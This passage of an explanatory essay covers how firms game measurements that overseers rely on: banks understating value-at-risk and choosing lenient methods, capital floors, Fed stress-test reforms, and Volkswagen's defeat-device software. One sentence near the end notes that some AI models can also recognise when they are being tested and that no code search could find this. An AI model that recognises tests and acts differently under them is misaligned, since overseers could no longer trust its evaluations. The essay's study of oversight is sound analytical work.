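The honest bank holds the most capital on average. Because the multiplier stops at 4, a bank that reports less than three quarters of its true VaR needs less capital than an honest bank, even in the red zone. The Committee set the increases with allowance for extreme losses being more common in real markets than the normal distribution implies, but a bank can still reduce its required capital by underreporting. If anything deters it, it is closer scrutiny, an order to rebuild the model, or the loss of permission to use it, rather than the higher multiplier.

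### More exceptions after capital falls

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng looked for signs that banks act on this incentive. They collected VaR figures and exceptions for 497 bank-quarters from the financial reports of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models should produce. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards, so the models seemed to overstate risk in calm years and understated it during the crisis.

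The researchers compared each bank's exceptions with its equity (the shareholders' money in the bank) at the start of the quarter. When equity as a share of assets was one standard deviation lower, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, about twice the overall average. Begley and colleagues estimate, with some simplifying assumptions, that this corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low. The VaR-based capital charge at these banks averaged $1.67 billion in 2008, and a fifth of that is about $330 million.

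Exceptions are a good measure for this purpose because taking more risk does not by itself increase them. A bank that doubles its positions should also double its VaR, so its losses should still exceed VaR on one day in 100. The comparison also controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter.

One objection is that some models were simply bad. A bank that was unprepared for the crisis might have lost capital and had many exceptions for the same reason, without deliberately understating its risk. The three economists reply that large banks update their models regularly and should not be surprised quarter after quarter. They also tested the objection using the boundary between the green and yellow zones. Another exception may bring a green bank an investigation and a higher multiplier. A yellow bank is already under investigation, so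 it risks less by understating its VaR. The incentive to understate therefore changes abruptly between four exceptions and five, where model quality should not.

They sorted banks by their exceptions over the previous three quarters. An accurate model should average less than one exception a quarter, so banks with up to three could expect to end the year in the green zone. Those banks averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while banks with four to eight averaged 2.38. The gap was similar when the comparison covered only banks with two or three past exceptions, which averaged 0.50, and banks with four to seven, which averaged 2.48.

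This gap could have other causes. A bank with more past exceptions is more likely to have a poor model or to be trading in a turbulent market, and either would produce more exceptions next time. Only 24 bank-quarters fell in the yellow group, too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a steady rise. Low equity provides better evidence, because it had a stronger link with exceptions in the yellow group than in the green one. This difference grew as the researchers narrowed the comparison, although it was only marginally significant in the full sample. The link was also stronger at banks with large trading businesses, which save more from a low VaR, and after a bank's share price had done badly, when new equity is harder to raise. A bad model could explain any one of these results, but it is hard to see why it would produce all of them.

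### Choosing a softer method

Begley and his colleagues also found that reported VaR responded less to past market volatility when a bank had little equity, which suggests that banks used their freedom in modelling to keep the figure down. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, directly examined the methods that 17 large banks disclosed between 2002 and 2019 and compared three choices that the rules leave to the bank.

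Banks can generate the possible losses behind their value-at-risk (VaR) figure in different ways. In historical simulation, the bank applies past price changes to its current positions. In Monte Carlo simulation, it draws random scenarios from estimated volatilities and correlations, which can include combinations that have never occurred. In the most cautious estimates, banks using Monte Carlo reported a VaR about 10% higher. Banks that scaled up a one-day figure reported 13% more than banks that modelled ten days directly. The largest difference came from the length of the price history, with banks that used more than the required one year reporting about 50% more risk.

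Banks with little equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. Outside volatile periods, the less conservative methods did not lead to frequent exceptions, so banks rarely incurred backtesting penalties for using them.

None of these choices breaks a rule, and a bank can have good reasons for each. Historical simulation is simpler, requires no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution, and has become more popular. Banks using it might also hold safer portfolios, in which case a lower VaR would be correct. The published version of the study, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), makes this less likely, because banks using this more lenient method had more market risk but reported less.

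Supervisors could prescribe the stricter methods, as the three economists suggest. But the economists also found that banks' modelling choices were already becoming more alike, and they warn that if all banks use similar models, the whole system is exposed to the risks those models miss.

### Fees that hide trading losses

The backtest also depends on what the bank counts as its profit or loss. VaR measures how much the positions held at the close of one day could lose by the next. A trading division also earns fees and commissions, and makes or loses money on positions it opens and closes during the day. If the bank includes these amounts, it is testing the model against results the model was not designed to predict.

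Suppose a bank's true VaR is $12 million, but it reports $10 million. If it earns a steady $2 million a day in fees and adds them to its trading result, a $12 million loss on its positions appears as a $10 million loss. The bank's losses then exceed its reported VaR on one day in 100, the rate expected if the figure were accurate, so the test doesn't reveal that the figure is a sixth too low.

The Committee warned in 1996 that fee income could hide faults, and urged banks to develop the ability to test against both their actual results and the results they would have had if their closing positions had stayed unchanged. Most banks did not report doing the second test. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, searched the annual reports of the 200 largest commercial banks for 2005 to 2008. Fewer than 6% of the banks in their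 sample tested their models with clean data. Fees and commissions were removed by 7.1%, and trading during the day by 28.2%.

Banks with clean data averaged 6.12 exceptions, compared with 3.18 for the whole sample. Using the Committee's zones, the researchers estimated that the test would reject 23.5% of models when the data were clean and 10.8% when the data included both fees and trading during the day. They estimated that the effect could reduce an average bank's market-risk capital by up to 17%. Since clean data were more common at the largest banks and in Europe, some of the gap may reflect differences between the banks.

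The Spanish bank La Caixa published both versions, which removes that problem. In 2007, it had eight exceptions with clean data and three with its full results, so the choice of data alone would have moved it from yellow to green. In 2008, it had more exceptions with its full results, nine compared with five, because volatile trading during the day outweighed the fees. Including other income can therefore make a good model look bad or a bad model look good.

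Frésard and colleagues also offer another explanation for the very low exception counts of 2002 to 2006, which Begley and his colleagues took as a sign of cautious reporting. Fee income could have hidden some of the exceptions. In 2006, US regulators proposed removing fees from the test. Banks mostly agreed that this made more sense, but objected that it would be extremely burdensome.

### The London Whale

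In 2012, London traders at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The office invested the bank's surplus deposits. The press called one of the traders the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its account, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in 2013.

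In January 2012, the office's growing positions pushed its VaR over its limit and helped push the whole bank over the bank-wide limit. One of the office's analysts had developed a new VaR model, and the office pressed for quick approval. The bank's internal model reviewers approved it at the end of the month, although staff had to copy data into its spreadsheets by hand. The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and left room for more trading. The bank had told its federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, that the new model would reduce the figure by almost half, and the regulator did not challenge it. The bank later found errors in the model's formulas and went back to the old one.

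Investors also saw the lower figure. According to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* (2012), JPMorgan reported a VaR of $67 million for the office in the first quarter, up from $60 million a year earlier, without disclosing that it had changed the model. In May, it restated the figure as $129 million using the old method, more than double the year-earlier figure.

The office used this VaR for its internal limits and the bank reported it in its accounts; it was not the ten-day figure in the capital formula. JPMorgan expected losses to exceed it on five days in 100. If a bank halves a correct VaR of that kind, its losses should exceed the halved figure on about 21 days in 100, so a few months of accurately reported results would normally reveal the error. But the traders were also valuing their own positions too favourably, and the bank later reduced its first-quarter revenue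 by $660 million. A backtest can't count losses that the bank has not yet recorded. The Chief Investment Office influenced both the model and the results that should have been used to test it.

### JPMorgan's multiplier in 2025

JPMorgan's later experience shows the rule working as intended. The bank had two exceptions in each of three consecutive quarters, beginning in late 2024. On the worst day, its loss was 262% of its VaR, according to *JP Morgan's VAR limits blown twice during haywire Q1* in the trade publication Risk.net. The last two exceptions came in the second quarter of 2025, when new US tariffs unsettled markets. The six exceptions raised the multiplier to 3.5.

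People familiar with the bank told Global Trading that the increase followed automatically from the count, although its article, *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*, presented the increase as a crackdown by the Federal Reserve. The bank's regulatory report for the quarter (JPMorgan Chase, 2025) supports the sources' account. Nobody had to prove that the model was faulty, and the bank could not cancel the increase by blaming the tariffs.

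The same report gives the bank's average ten-day VaR as $211 million, which at a multiplier of 3.5 means a capital charge of about $740 million. The bank also held $1,543 million against stressed VaR, a measure regulators added after the 2007–09 crisis that uses prices from a year of severe market stress. At a multiplier of 3, the two charges together would have been about $326 million lower. That difference corresponds to the $4.1 billion rise in risk-weighted assets that Risk.net reported in *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan's market RWAs*.

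For JPMorgan, $326 million is a small amount, about 0.1% of its $303 billion of core capital. The bank must fund that amount with equity, but does not pay it as a fine. If equity costs 10 percentage points a year more than debt, the penalty costs about $33 million a year. Global Trading put the bank's average trading revenue in that quarter at $139 million a day.

The test was better than the ones Frésard and his colleagues examined. JPMorgan now excludes fees, commissions and income from trading during the day, and it notes that this income may more than offset a loss in the backtest. But its ordinary VaR still uses twelve months of price history, the minimum, so it is slow to rise when a calm year ends. An accurate model would have six or more exceptions in only about 4% of years. These six came in volatile markets, however, and the count alone cannot distinguish a weak model from a bad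 year.

Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, found that penalties of this size give banks only a weak reason to improve. In data on 19 banks from 2002 to 2016, penalties made banks slightly more likely to report switching to a model with higher capital requirements. Those models performed worse in later tests, which suggests that a method described as stricter does not necessarily produce a more accurate VaR.

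### Expected shortfall and tests of single desks

In its 2019 standard, the Basel Committee replaced VaR as the basis for market-risk capital with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. JPMorgan's figures show that large US banks were still using VaR in 2025. Unlike VaR, expected shortfall reflects the size of rare losses. Suppose a position earns a little on 199 days in 200 and loses $100 million on the other. Its 99% VaR is zero, because it loses money on fewer than one day in 100. It would produce only 1.25 exceptions a year on average and would almost always stay in the green zone. Its expected shortfall is close to $20 million, since the large loss makes up a fifth of the worst 2.5% of days.

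The bank must also calibrate expected shortfall to a period of market stress, so a calm year no longer lowers the requirement as it lowered ordinary VaR. But expected shortfall depends on a few extreme days and is harder to test. Mariathasan and colleagues point out that it can be more sensitive than VaR to how much price history the bank uses, and that supervisors will keep using VaR for backtests and the extra charges based on them.

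The reform halved both the base multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, and the largest addition to it, from 1 to 0.5. The maximum increase in capital is therefore still one third. Relative to the requirement, the penalty is about as strong as before, contrary to Sizova's argument that the reform weakened the penalties by halving them.

The 2019 standard also requires tests of each trading desk, a group of traders with a common strategy. In a bank-wide test, gains on one desk can hide losses on another, and a model that fails badly for one kind of instrument may still pass. In 1996 the Committee had suggested that banks break their results down by trading unit, but only as extra evidence for banks in the yellow zone. Under the 2019 standard, a desk loses permission to use the model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. The first limit is generous,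 because by the Committee's 1996 probabilities, a desk whose losses exceed its VaR five times as often as they should has about a 52% chance of staying within it.

A second desk-level test compares the daily profit or loss that the risk model calculates with the one that the bank's main pricing systems calculate for the same unchanged positions. This can show the supervisor that the model omits something that affects prices, even in a year without large losses. A desk that clearly fails either test must calculate its capital under the standard rules.

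## Capital rules and tests that do not rest on the bank's model

If a trading desk's model fails, the bank falls back on the Basel Committee's standard rules, which do not depend on the bank's own assessment of its risk. In 2017 the Committee agreed to use these rules to limit how much a bank can lower its capital requirement with models that pass. Other safeguards include requirements that are not based on risk, inspections of the bank's model, and replacing that model with one the supervisor runs.

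### The output floor

The output floor requires a bank to calculate its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved models and once with the standard rules alone, and to use a figure of at least 72.5% of the standard total. If the standard rules give 100 and the models give 50, the bank uses 72.5, and at the 8% minimum capital ratio it needs 5.8 in capital instead of 4. Lowering the model estimate further, to 40, would not reduce the 5.8.

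The floor does not prevent understatements that keep the bank's total above it. If the standard rules give 100 and accurate models would give 90, a bank could bring its modelled figure down to 72.5 and reduce its capital requirement by almost a fifth before the floor had any effect. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, a high figure for one portfolio can also offset a low figure for another. If two portfolios each count for 100 under the standard rules and the models give 110 for one, they can give as little as 35 for the other before the floor adds anything.

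The bank still supplies the facts the standard rules use, such as how much it has lent, what a mortgaged house is worth and whether a borrower has stopped paying. A loan missing from the records lowers both totals.

Banks object that the floor makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk, which is true for a bank at the floor. Suppose such a bank lends €100 million to companies without a credit rating, which normally carry a standard risk weight of 100%. While the floor binds, these loans add €5.8 million to its capital requirement whether the companies' probability of default (PD) is 0.05% or 10%. Under the bank's own models, the loans would have required €1.6 million at the lower PD and €15.4 million at the higher one. Like Basel I's flat weights, the floor then gives the bank a reason to prefer weak companies, at least until the risky loans lift the total calculated by its models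 back above the floor.

GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, a 2016 opinion article written while the Committee was still consulting on the floor, put the banks' case more bluntly. It asked why a bank would keep paying for advanced models once they brought almost no benefit, and cited Credit Suisse's estimate that a 70% floor could lower the bank's capital ratio by up to two percentage points. The article also defended differences of opinion between banks, which let assets move to whoever most wants the risk and make herding less likely. The herding argument is the better one, because a bank that would stop measuring its credit risk once this no longer saved capital was probably not using the measurements much to decide whom to lend to.

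### Minimum inputs and the leverage ratio

Minimum values for model inputs apply to each loan, so they catch low estimates that a check on the bank-wide total misses. But the minimums are low enough that they stop only extreme estimates. A 2.5-year corporate loan with the minimum PD of 0.05% and the minimum loss given default (LGD) of 25% has a risk weight of about 11%.

The 2017 agreement went further for loans to banks and large companies, withdrawing the advanced version of the internal ratings-based approach. A bank can still estimate these borrowers' PDs but must use the LGD set by the rules, so it can no longer offset a cautious PD with an optimistic LGD. GlobalCapital complained that minimum inputs apply regardless of a bank's actual losses. That can be unfair to a bank with very safe borrowers, though few banks have enough of them to prove how safe they are.

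The leverage ratio does not take risk into account, so a bank cannot lower the requirement by shading its risk estimates. The ratio divides a bank's tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, by its total assets and some of its commitments, and the Basel rules require at least 3%. A bank needs €3 million of this capital for €100 million of loans, even if its models show almost no risk. If the risk-based tier 1 requirement is 8.5%, including the standard buffer, the leverage ratio becomes the tighter limit once the average risk weight falls below about 35%. But a government bond requires as much capital under the leverage ratio as a loan of the same size to a struggling company, so a bank at this limit has a reason to sell the bond and make the loan.

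In November 2025, US regulators relaxed the stricter leverage ratio that applies to the largest banks, partly to support the market in government debt. Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff memo *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, wrote that the change reinforces the ratio's role as a backstop. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had been its vice chair for supervision until early 2025, opposed it. In his *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025), he wrote that it lowered capital requirements at the largest groups' banking subsidiaries by $219 billion and weakened the backstop. Both can be right, because lowering a limit that banks routinely hit turns it into a backstop, but a misleading model can then reduce a bank's capital further before the bank reaches the limit.

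### Supervisors who inspect the models

The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014 and inherited models that national supervisors had approved by differing standards. In its targeted review of internal models, which ended in 2021, the ECB carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,000 shortcomings. The review raised risk-weighted assets in the portfolios it covered by about €275 billion, or 12%, which requires €22 billion of extra capital at the 8% minimum. The ECB still concluded that banks could keep using their models once they had corrected the shortcomings.

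Some of the 12% came from add-ons that the ECB imposed until a bank repaired its model, so the percentage is not an exact measure of how far the banks had understated their risk. But if the mistakes had been random, correcting them should have lowered some figures and raised others, with a much smaller effect on the total.

An inspected model is still the bank's own work, and the inspection is limited by how many inspectors there are and what powers they have. In the United States, both have shrunk. Barr (2026) says in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* that the Fed's supervisory staff has been cut by over 30%. In April 2026, regulators also replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the risk of faulty models. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize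 a bank solely for departing from it.

### How hard to check

In *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (2019), Jean-Edouard Colliard, an economist at HEC Paris, studied how much supervisors should inspect banks' risk models. In his theory, a bank can choose an optimistic model, and the supervisor can discourage this with expensive audits. The more a bank's capital requirement falls when its reported risk falls, the more the bank gains from optimism, and the more auditing the supervisor has to do. The supervisor therefore does best to make capital requirements less sensitive to risk than it would if banks' models were honest, because this saves on audits. This justifies, up to a point, the blunt requirements that banks complain about. Colliard also shows that a national supervisor may knowingly tolerate a biased model if it finds the international requirement too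 high, because it can lower the requirement in practice by not looking closely.

In *Regulating a Model* (2019), Yaron Leitner and Bilge Yilmaz show that inspection can also discourage a bank from learning about its own risk. A bank in their theory can build several models and choose which to show the supervisor. Suppose its present model gives risk-weighted assets of 70, and it could build another from better data that might give 60 or 90. If the supervisor sees only what the bank submits, the bank can build the second model, learn from it, and submit whichever gives the lower figure. If the supervisor is likely to find every model, a result of 90 would raise the bank's capital requirement, so the bank may prefer not to build the second model at all.

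Leitner and Yilmaz conclude that close monitoring is best when a bank has so much to gain from knowing its risk that it will build the model anyway, or so little to gain that leniency would not persuade it to. Between these extremes, a supervisor may learn more by checking less. This is theory, and a supervisor would find it hard to tell which case applies to a given bank. But if it is right, close monitoring can discourage some banks from building models, a loss that the ECB's count of shortcomings in existing models could not include.

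### The Federal Reserve's own models

A supervisor can avoid this problem by building the model itself. The US stress test began in 2009, when investors did not believe what large banks said about their mortgage losses. Barr (2025), one of the officials involved, recalls in the speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that regulators tested 19 banks against a deeper recession than forecasters expected and required 10 of them to raise a combined $75 billion. In that first round, supervisors reviewed the banks' own data and modelling assumptions. In the annual tests since then, the Fed has projected most losses with models it builds and runs, using detailed data from the banks.

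The Fed writes a scenario with 28 variables, such as house prices and the unemployment rate, which must peak at 10% or more. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock. The Fed's models turn the scenario into losses and income for each bank and project its ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets. Since 2020 the result has set part of the bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. The buffer equals the fall in the ratio from its starting point to its lowest point, plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. A bank whose ratio would fall from 12% to 9%, and whose dividends equal 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, gets a buffer of 3.5%.

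A bank can't reduce this buffer by choosing a more favourable model, but it can change what it holds when the test takes place. Barr's speech describes how some banks in the late 2010s bought short-term hedges that would pay out in a recession much like the Fed's scenario. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, they would have become prohibitively expensive to renew. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice, but banks had been able to prepare for the test even when they knew only part of how it worked.

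Banks can also influence these tests through the data they supply. In a separate *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Barr objected to a new version of the model that projects banks' revenue, because it would rely on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses. He expected banks to make those estimates more optimistic over time.

### Publishing the test in advance

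In December 2024, banking trade associations sued the Fed to make it publish its models and scenarios in draft for public comment, shortly after the Fed had announced that it would. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the Fed's board adopted the change by six votes to one, with Barr against. Under the final rule of 30 September 2026, the Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. It will also average each bank's two most recent results to set the buffer. 鲍 (Bao), in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that averaging starts in 2028, so that it uses only results from models that have been through public comment.

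The Fed expects the changes to reduce the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging two years of results would have roughly that effect by itself. If a bank's result jumps from 3% to 5% and stays there, its buffer rises to 4% in the first year and 5% in the second. This protects banks from noise in the test, but if the bank has become riskier, half of the extra capital is required a year late.

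The case for publication is that a bank should be able to see how the Fed arrives at a requirement worth billions of dollars. In another Fed staff memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability of the Board's stress testing framework*, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) argued that banks could then plan their capital better, outside experts could find mistakes in the models, and investors could judge each bank's risk more accurately. They also warned that publication might lead all banks to rely on the Fed's way of measuring risk, a "model monoculture", and that the Fed might be slow to change its models while risks built up in areas the models treated lightly.

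Barr compared publishing the models to handing out the questions before an exam. A bank that knows the equations can move into assets whose risk the Fed's models underestimate, and if many banks do so, they become exposed to the same losses. He also expected the comments to favor lower capital requirements, since banks will object to the parts of a model that raise their requirements and keep quiet about the parts that understate their risk. He cited the precedent of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose official stress test became formulaic before 2008 and missed their growing risks.

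The Fed's proposal included some protection against banks preparing for a particular scenario. It moved the date of the tested balance sheets from 31 December to 30 September, about two weeks before the Fed publishes its draft scenario, so a bank can't rearrange them after reading the draft. The Fed picks a separate date for trading positions, from a range that the proposal widened. Under the final rule, Bao reported, banks with large trading businesses face two market shocks a year, and the one with the larger loss counts. These measures do less to stop a bank from studying the models, which stay much the same from year to year, and gradually shifting its lending towards risks they don't capture.

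There are early signs of the slowness that Barr feared. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on the models. Barr dissented, calling the frozen buffers outdated in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026). One delay during a changeover is weak evidence of a lasting problem, but it meant that the 2026 test had no effect on the buffers.

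Barr would rather stop using the test to set capital. A fixed rule would set the buffers instead, and the Fed could then keep its models secret, change them quickly and try several scenarios. He accepted that such buffers would fit individual banks less well. According to Bao, Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, similarly thinks the Fed should use the test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. A secret test is hard for banks to prepare for but also hard for them to contest, and publishing it makes both easier. Banks have a stronger claim to see how the Fed reached a result when more money depends on it.

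### Models for trading but not for lending

In March 2026, US regulators proposed to stop using banks' internal models to set capital requirements for credit risk, but not for market risk. The OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) explains that, under the rules in force, the largest banks calculate their requirements twice, once under standard rules and once with their own models, and must comply with the stricter result. A credit model can therefore raise a US bank's requirement but never bring it below the standard one. The proposal would replace both calculations with a single new set of standard rules. Aiken, Barger and their colleagues wrote that the models had added complexity and burden without matching benefits. According to Forvis Mazars, a consultancy, the agencies also argued that thin data and subjective judgments about extreme losses had produced unwarranted differences between banks.

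For market risk, the regulators would still let banks use their own models. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), a fact sheet, describes a switch from value-at-risk to expected shortfall, and a new standard method that would serve as a "credible fallback". But in his dissent that month, Barr pointed out that the proposal has no output floor and makes the standard method's result a cap on market-risk capital. The table shows the effect on capital when the standard method gives 100. For simplicity, it applies the Basel floor to one type of risk, although the real floor applies to the bank's total.

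| Bank's model gives | Basel's 72.5% floor | US rules in force for credit risk | US proposal for market risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 72.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 130 | 130 | 130 | 100 |

Under the cap, using a model can lower a bank's capital requirement but cannot raise it above the level set by the standard rules. According to Barr, the proposal also shrinks Basel's extra charge for risks with too few market prices to model reliably, where a supervisor is least able to check the model. Backtesting and the Fed's market shock would still limit understatement of risk. But the Fed has proposed to soften that shock too, and the staff memo justifies this by citing the higher requirements in the new market-risk rules.

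Keeping models for trading while dropping them for lending makes sense in one respect, because a bad model shows up much faster in trading results than in loan defaults. Abolishing credit models for capital purposes also removes the main reason to bias them. A bank could build the second model in Leitner and Yilmaz's theory without fearing that the results would raise its capital requirement. The new standard rules would still rely partly on the bank's judgment. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, noted in her *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that US law forbids basing risk weights on outside credit ratings. The proposal gives better treatment to companies of good credit quality, so the bank must judge which ones qualify.

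Bowman called the end of credit-risk models the proposal's biggest departure from the Basel standard and said it makes US banks hold more capital than foreign competitors. But the staff expected requirements for traditional lending to fall compared with the current US rules. They estimated that the new rules would raise the largest banks' core capital requirements by 1.4% because of higher charges for trading. They also estimated that all the pending changes together, including those to the stress test and to an extra charge on the biggest banks, would lower those requirements by 4.8%.

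The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) supports the reductions and argues that markets price bank risk faster and better than any committee of regulators. But investors need information to set those prices, and in 2008 they could not get credible figures from the banks. The R Street article, from July 2026, expected a final US rule no earlier than late 2026. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that the proposal set no date for banks to comply.

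The European Union and the United Kingdom kept credit models but put a floor under their results. The EU's floor took effect in January 2025 at 50% of the standard total and rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030, with concessions for some mortgages and unrated companies that last beyond 2030. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set its floor to start at 60% in January 2027 and also reach 72.5% in 2030. Both have been slower with the new rules for trading, partly because they were waiting to see what the United States would do. The EU delayed them until 2027, and the British regulator gave banks until 2028 to adopt the new internal models for market risk.

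## Independent measurement in car emissions, nuclear inspection and pollution audits

The Federal Reserve runs its own stress-test models, but it uses the banks' data. Overseers of cars, nuclear plants and factories can go further, because exhaust, uranium and waste water are physical things that someone other than the company can measure again. These overseers still depend on the company to build the car or let inspectors in, so they have had to decide which part of the measurement to remove from its control.

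### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model in the United States. According to Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department, the company sought certificates for its diesel cars by submitting results from tests that followed the EPA's published procedure and its own description of every device that could change how the emission controls worked. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) issued certificates based on what Volkswagen told them.

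The EPA wrote the test and set the limit, so Volkswagen could not choose a more lenient method the way a bank can. But Volkswagen knew in advance how fast the car had to go at each second of the test. In the main US test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed speed curve for 31 minutes and 17.8 km. Publishing the curve lets any laboratory repeat the test and compare results, but it also lets an engineer write software that recognises the test.

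Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed that software from the code in the cars' engine computers and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. Nearly every time the engine started, the software put the car in its clean mode, then checked for signs that the car was not being tested. From 2007, it compared the distance the car had covered with the distance expected at that point in each of several official tests. If the distance fell outside the permitted range for one test, the software ruled that test out for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out all of them, it turned the emission controls down. A car doing 100 km/h on a motorway covers the whole distance of the main US test in under 11 minutes, so the software would soon rule that test out.

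The software could safely mistake ordinary driving for a test, because the car would only run clean for longer. The opposite mistake could have exposed the scheme. A version from December 2014, when California was already investigating Volkswagen, also checked the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer during a test on rollers. For some of the looser test profiles, the software ruled out a test if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees from centre for over a second.

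Volkswagen had a reason to turn the emission controls down. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces nitrogen oxides (NOx), the pollutant at issue, but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, without this change the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles instead of the required 120,000.

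Certification missed all this because the laboratory readings were accurate. The cars had low emissions in the laboratory, and a regulator who repeated the test with its own equipment would have got the same result. The regulator's only reason to suspect that the result didn't reflect emissions on the road was an earlier case involving General Motors. From 1991 to 1995, the company's Cadillacs polluted more with the air conditioning on, but laboratories tested them with it off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine.

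### Road tests for $69,387

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired the emissions research centre at West Virginia University (CAFEE) to run the tests that exposed Volkswagen. The ICCT wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet strict limits, not to find fraud, according to the centre's timeline (CAFEE, 2019). It chose diesels sold in the United States because the limits there were tighter.

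For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable analysers and drove them on five routes in California. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) also tested two of the cars on rollers in its own laboratory. Two of the three cars had high emissions, and both were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms.

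| Car | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the US limit | NOx in the official laboratory test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 15 to 35 | About 0.5 |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 5 to 20 | About 0.4 |
| Another maker's car with urea injection | 1 or less, but about 10 on a hilly route | Not tested |

These gaps were hard to dismiss. The researchers had checked all three cars for faults and found none, and had driven with warm engines, which should pollute less than the cold engine at the start of the laboratory test. The results still depended on the route. The second Volkswagen averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, but stayed below it on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on. An overseer who tested the car only on such stretches might have passed it.

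Thompson and colleagues did not know why the cars polluted so much, and they limited their conclusions to the three they had tested. It took regulators another 16 months to get an explanation from Volkswagen. The company announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, and in September 2015 its engineers admitted to CARB that they had used a defeat device, the legal term for a design that weakens emission controls in normal driving. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that they admitted this after both agencies had demanded an explanation. The agencies had the power to enforce that demand, which the university researchers lacked.

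The road tests took control of the test conditions away from the company at very little cost. The university's award was $69,387, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 cars, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Few overseers can get independent measurements so cheaply. Anyone can obtain a car and measure its emissions, but an outsider has no such access to a bank's loan book.

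European officials had more warning. The European Commission's research centre had already found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the legal limit on the road, and ICCT (2014) mentions a Commission working group that was preparing road tests a year before the scandal. From September 2017, new car types in the EU had to pass an emissions test of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, with portable measuring equipment on board. The rules at first allowed NOx emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and from 2020 up to 1.43 times.

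A road test shows that a car pollutes, but it doesn't show whether the cause is fraud, a fault or a steep hill. A carmaker can also prepare for an approval test on the road, because it knows when the test will take place and what kinds of driving the rules allow. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* therefore calls for enforcement tests outside the approval process.

Regulators could also read the code. Contag and colleagues built a program that searched 924 versions of Volkswagen's engine software, usually in under two minutes each, and found a possible defeat device in 406. The program searched for the distance curves that the software used to recognise official tests, so it would miss devices that worked another way. The researchers had to find the device in Fiat's 500X by hand because it used a timer. Official tests are short, so the car could keep its emissions low until a test would have ended.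 Some AI models can also recognise tests, but they contain no distance curves for a program like this to find.

### Nuclear inspectors and the operator's records

Nuclear material is kept at secured sites, where nobody can measure it without the operator's help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must check that countries that promised under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Under the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material and the IAEA audits them.

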